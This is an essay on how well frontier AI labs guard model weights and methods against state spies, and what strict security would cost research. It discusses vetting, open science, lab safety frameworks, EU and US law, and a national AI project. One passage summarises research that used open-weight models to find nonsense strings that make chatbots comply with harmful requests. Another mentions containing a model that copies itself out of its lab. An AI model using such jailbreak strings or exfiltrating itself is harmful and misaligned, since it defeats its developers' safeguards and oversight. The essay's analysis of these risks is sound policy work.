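Compartments limit what one spy can take, and vetting is meant to reduce the number of spies. Dean guesses that about 0.5 percent of staff with access to a leading American lab's recent secrets leak them to China, either as spies or under coercion. He bases this loosely on the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's thousand most important people. If each person's risk is independent, a lab with 1,000 such people almost certainly has at least one leaker. With 200 people the chance is 63 percent, and with 100 it is 39 percent. Vetting that halved the rate would help about as much as halving the number of people with access, without denying access to useful colleagues.

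The rate is a guess, and private vetting may not halve it, even if labs follow the proposals of Thiergart and colleagues. They suggest that labs interview both the candidates for the most sensitive posts and their references, and repeat the screening every 13 months for those they hire.

The danger is that labs or the government would use birthplace as a shortcut. Foreign-born researchers are a very large part of American AI. In the think tank MacroPolo's study of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, 38 percent of those in its top tier who worked at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The New York Times reported that the 11 researchers Meta named for its new superintelligence lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, seven of them from China. The labs don't regularly publish figures, so outsiders don't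 know the foreign-born share of their whole staff.

The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Suspicion could drive more of them away. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department set out to catch economic spies and also pursued academics over undisclosed ties to China. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities and reported in 2023 that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Many who consider leaving may stay, but a lab that drives out a good researcher may give a rival more knowledge than a spy could steal.

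Birthplace is also a poor test. Ted Hall, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos, grew up in New York. Fermi and Szilard were both immigrants, and Aschenbrenner treats their silence about graphite as his model of good secrecy. In 1940, US Army intelligence advised against employing either of them on secret work. If the government had followed that advice, Aschenbrenner's preferred policy would have failed at the start.

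None of this rules out vetting. A Chinese-born researcher with family in China may face pressure that an American colleague does not, and a lab could respond by asking everyone about foreign pressure and helping those who report it. American law bars employers from rejecting people for their national origin, with an exception for jobs under federal security rules. Checking all staff for debts, undisclosed payments and unexplained downloads would take some time and reduce their privacy. Excluding Chinese nationals would slow the lab's research far more, and it would still have to watch everyone else.

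### What would open science lose?

Advocates of open science argue that secrecy slows the people who practise it as well as their rivals. In 2020 OpenAI published rules for how large to make a model with a given computing budget. Two years later DeepMind showed that labs had been building models too large and training them on too little text. Its Chinchilla model outperformed one four times its size that had used the same computing power. OpenAI could learn from this correction, which might have come later if it had kept its rules secret.

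Outside researchers find dangers as well as errors. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used models with public weights to find strings of near-nonsense that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed products such as ChatGPT. Academic safety researchers rarely have the money to train a large model, so they need access to someone else's. Other scientists also can't check a result if the model behind it is secret.

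The best historical evidence concerns patents. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government ordered secret during the Second World War. The government lifted most of the orders together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay hidden for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Long secrecy reduced the number of later inventions that built on the hidden ones. An earlier version of the study found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). Some firms also moved their research away from fields where the government kept imposing secrecy.

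But the policy largely kept the inventions secret. Gross tracked new technical terms from the titles of secret patents and found that they rarely appeared in print until the war ended. The study is therefore evidence both that secrecy can work and that it slows other inventors. Because citations measure the effect on those other inventors, the 15 percent fall doesn't measure the slowdown inside a firm that keeps its own secret.

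Frontier AI companies already withhold, for commercial reasons, much of the research that strict security would keep them from publishing, so the additional loss would be smaller. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design and training method out of its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

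Strict security could still reduce the openness that remains despite commercial secrecy. The labs publish safety research and let some outsiders test their models, and their staff meet at conferences. ISL4 would put publications under review and ISL5 would limit travel, so a lab would have to decide which safety findings to release and how outside testers could work without seeing protected methods. Strict security would also slow work inside the lab, even if the lab already keeps its research secret for commercial reasons. A company that no longer publishes can still let its own teams read one another's results, but at ISL5 it would have to stop many of them from doing so.

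## Will AI labs accept the cost, and should governments make them?

A lab that slows its research to protect it bears the whole slowdown but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose two American labs each advance by 0.5 OOM a year, and one adopts security rules that slow it by 10 percent. Each year it falls another 0.05 OOM behind the other, which is about five weeks of progress. Customers and investors may prefer the faster lab, and so may researchers who dislike the rules. The country gains little, because a Chinese intelligence service that can't get into the slower lab can probably steal similar methods from the faster one. If both labs adopt the rules, neither loses ground to the other, and China can't steal the methods from either.

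Labs have selfish reasons for some security, since commercial rivals would like their methods too. But if China's army ran a stolen American model, the harm to the United States would far exceed the lab's lost sales. So even a lab whose managers fully agreed with Situational Awareness would tend to adopt less security than would be best for the country.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about safety in general in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it puts a firm standard of security against states among the recommendations.

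### What the labs have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary framework that ties precautions to what their models can do. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with that promise, but since 2024 the policy had also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

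The 2024 rewrite also narrowed the policy's aim from containment to security alone, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. Containment includes preventing a model from copying itself out of the company, as well as preventing theft.

Anthropic's main security standard, ASL-3, was meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and similar attackers. It excluded state hackers who specifically target the company and the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusions to all insiders compromised by a state and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that a company shouldn't weaken a security requirement just before it has to meet it.

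Anthropic's reason, according to its changelog, is that ASL-3 was for models that could help people with little training make biological or similar weapons. The danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That argument is reasonable for weapons misuse, but it doesn't work for the theft Aschenbrenner fears, which takes only one employee copying the file for China.

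In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped its promise to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its competitors did. It cited slow progress by governments and RAND's finding that the strongest protection was not yet possible and would need government help. In the current version, Anthropic recommends stricter security for any model that could replace all of its researchers or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. It recommends that every developer of such a model be able to argue that theft of the weights would not make a catastrophe much more likely, even if a leading state backed the thief. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4."

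That level looks too low for the aim, because a model that automates AI research would surely attract the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is meant to stop. But Anthropic adds that developers need not defend their weights against anyone bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If China joined such a regime, the necessary level of security would fall, so diplomacy could replace some of the security measures.

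Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If it has a model that crosses the research-automation threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Aschenbrenner hopes a leader will use its lead in a similar way. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a theft that erased the lead would also end the promise. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily slow down to do so.

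Anthropic's plans for what it will do alone are mostly research and monitoring. It intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including spying. In April, Anthropic (2026) said it had also launched "moonshot" projects on unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers. These efforts are worthwhile, but completing a security research project doesn't necessarily make a lab secure.

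OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for stronger security controls once a model's capabilities reach the level it labels High. It lists kinds of control, such as restricted access and several layers of defence, but doesn't specify what class of attacker they must stop. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards and security would be good enough. But if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

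Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it. It refers to RAND's general goals for each level, not its list of measures, so the company decides how to meet those goals. Google DeepMind also says that some measures benefit society much less if only one company adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on others doing the same.

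| Lab and version | Security | Attackers left out | Condition about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keeps ASL-3 or better; recommends SL4 to the industry for the most dangerous models | Under ASL-3, sophisticated insiders and states using new methods | Won't commit to SL4 alone |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stronger controls at High; a halt at Critical until it has set a standard | Not specified | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them |
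| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommends SL2 to SL4, rising with capability | Top-priority state operations, even at SL4 | May depend on what others adopt |

None of the three promises SL5 or gives a figure for the slowdown. Google DeepMind did acknowledge when it introduced its framework in 2024 that stronger security could slow innovation.

Labs sometimes accept a delay. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But a lab that holds back a release loses sales but can still use the model for its own research. Anthropic, for example, was using its unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other internal work. Strict security would slow that internal work, so a lab's willingness to delay releases is weak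 evidence that it would accept strict security.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), writes that he takes the labs' frameworks seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the lab to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. Good release decisions aren't very reassuring about security against states, because a lab can judge whether a model seems safe to release but may never learn that someone has stolen it.

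### How well protected are the labs now?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and ordinary insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify them. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both labs' security, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3."

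Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt a fine distinction such as "just below SL3," since outsiders can miss a defence that the company keeps quiet about, though they can also miss a weakness. But the objection does little to undermine the main finding, because Anthropic had conceded it in August. In its risk report that month, as Faisal describes it, Anthropic called the protection of Claude Opus 4 and stronger models inadequate. It said its safeguards were not meant to handle sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using chains of undiscovered software flaws, and that no frontier developer met the higher standard. So Anthropic and its assessors may disagree about SL3, but neither thinks the company has reached SL4.

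The same risk report describes a security incident that Anthropic contained within 90 minutes of learning of it, with no model weights taken, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is a good sign, but it is evidence only about an intrusion the company noticed.

Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what staff can see. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these measures could slow model development but doesn't say by how much. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks, and that they should "frankly be required to do a lot more." If she is right, the labs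 could improve their security a good deal by spending more, before they have to give up much research speed.

AI labs have started to tighten security. OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, it said it had begun to limit outgoing bandwidth. Until July 2026, it promised to show complete risk reports to all regular staff. It now promises to show them to at least 200 people, partly because some of the contents need to be more compartmentalized. Restricting the reports takes almost no research time, but fewer employees can now check the company's account of its own risks.

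### What the law requires

A law can require a lab to publish a security plan or to reach a certain level of security. Published plans help outsiders compare labs and catch broken promises, but only a required level stops a lab from gaining an advantage by choosing a weaker plan.

The European Union comes closer to requiring a particular level of security. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Each signatory must list the attackers its defences should stop, then put in place measures that stop them. The list must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect.

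A leading lab should expect attacks from Chinese intelligence, but the code doesn't name states or set a RAND level. An earlier draft included a minimum of SL3, which the final text dropped. Labs can also read "insiders" narrowly. Anthropic signed the code about two months after it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. Starting in August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so what counts as "adequate" will depend largely on what the Commission accepts.

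The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense because an attacker could download the better model for free. It also means that more models become exempt as open models improve.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large frontier developers to publish information, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or their own staff. They must follow what they publish, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But each lab chooses its own level of security and may later lower it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Labs must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. This rule would not require a lab to tell anyone if a foreign agency copied a model and quietly used it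 for research.

US policy has moved from compulsory reporting towards advice. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights. A national security memorandum a year later directed intelligence agencies to help labs defend against foreign spies. In January 2025 the outgoing administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, with security conditions for storing them abroad. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office. In May, two days before companies had to comply with the export rule, his administration announced that it would not enforce it.

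Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed defence and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats. The defence authorisation law passed that December goes further by directing the Defense Department to draw up security requirements for the AI it buys, which can bind companies through their contracts. The September 2026 warning about distillation was again advice. Neuberger's remark in December that labs should be required to do more suggests that Washington still leaves much to them.

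### Should the government take over?

Aschenbrenner's solution is a national project, which he expects the government to be running in some form by 2027 or 2028. The labs would join more or less voluntarily, as defence contractors work with the Pentagon, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. Because the labs would be merged, none would risk losing to an American competitor by slowing down for security, and the government could impose isolation and vetting on everyone at once. The race with China would remain, and Aschenbrenner wants the project partly to win it.

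Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in 2024 that the case for a single Western AI project is weaker than it looks. One project would have fewer points of entry to defend, but it would also be a more attractive target, and the government could improve security at several labs without merging them. They worry most that whoever controlled the only project would hold too much power. They also argue that a merger would reduce competition between American companies but might intensify competition between the United States and China.

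Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take that last danger further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if America tried to build a superintelligence that could dominate China, China would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and eventually perhaps with missile strikes on data centres. America would do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could deter both sides from a bid for dominance. They also want governments to keep chips and model weights away from rogue actors, such as terrorists who might use a model to build a biological weapon.

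If deterrence restrains China, an American lab can concentrate on keeping its weights from terrorists and criminals, and SL3 might be enough against most of them. But the lab would still want something like SL4, because North Korea has capable state hackers and little to lose, and because others could steal from China any model it had already stolen.

Excellent secrecy might even make the standoff less stable. Each side has to know roughly how far the other has got, and if China could see nothing inside American labs, it might attack too early. A lab could secure its weights while its government told China the size and purpose of its training runs, although China would need a way to check. The forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted in 2025 that such deterrence would work at all, because states can't observe AI progress the way they can count missiles, nobody has agreed where the red line is,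 and sabotage may delay a rival without stopping it.

Critics among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that have long worried about dangerous AI, tend to agree that the labs are insecure but reject the race. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed with Aschenbrenner in 2024 that superintelligence may come soon and that the situation is an emergency. But he thought nobody knew how to control such a system, so it hardly mattered which country built it first, and he wanted an international halt. Speeches about winning the race reach China as well as Congress, and Gideon Futerman argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes such an agreement harder to reach.

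Aschenbrenner replies that a treaty between equals would be unstable, because each side has too much reason to cheat when a few months' lead could be decisive. He would have America get well ahead first and then offer to share the benefits. His objection is serious for a treaty that relies on trust but weaker for one with inspections, and Anthropic now says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of frontier development. A treaty with inspections would also need good security, because a limit on training new models achieves little if a country can steal one that already exceeds it.

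Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of AI 2027, argued against secrecy in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. If only a few people inside a company or government know what its best system can do, he argued, few experts can notice that it is going wrong, and the people who know gain enormous power over everyone else. His argument applies to Aschenbrenner's project as much as to a private lab. But a lab can guard its weights and training methods while publishing what its models can do and what evidence it has that they are safe. Security and openness conflict mainly when the safety evidence would reveal a protected method, and in that case an inspector with a security clearance could review it.

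The government could also require a level of security and leave the labs private. If every American developer had to reach SL4 before using a model that automates AI research, none would lose ground to another American lab by complying. All of them would still slow down relative to China, so the rule would have to pass the same test as any other slowdown. It would burden labs less if those still far from such a model only had to prepare, by building suitable sites and ordering the right chips. The government could pay for some of that and share the classified threat assessments that Rosen says the labs need. It would also have to send in its own testers, because a lab that assesses its own security has an incentive to conclude that it has reached SL4.
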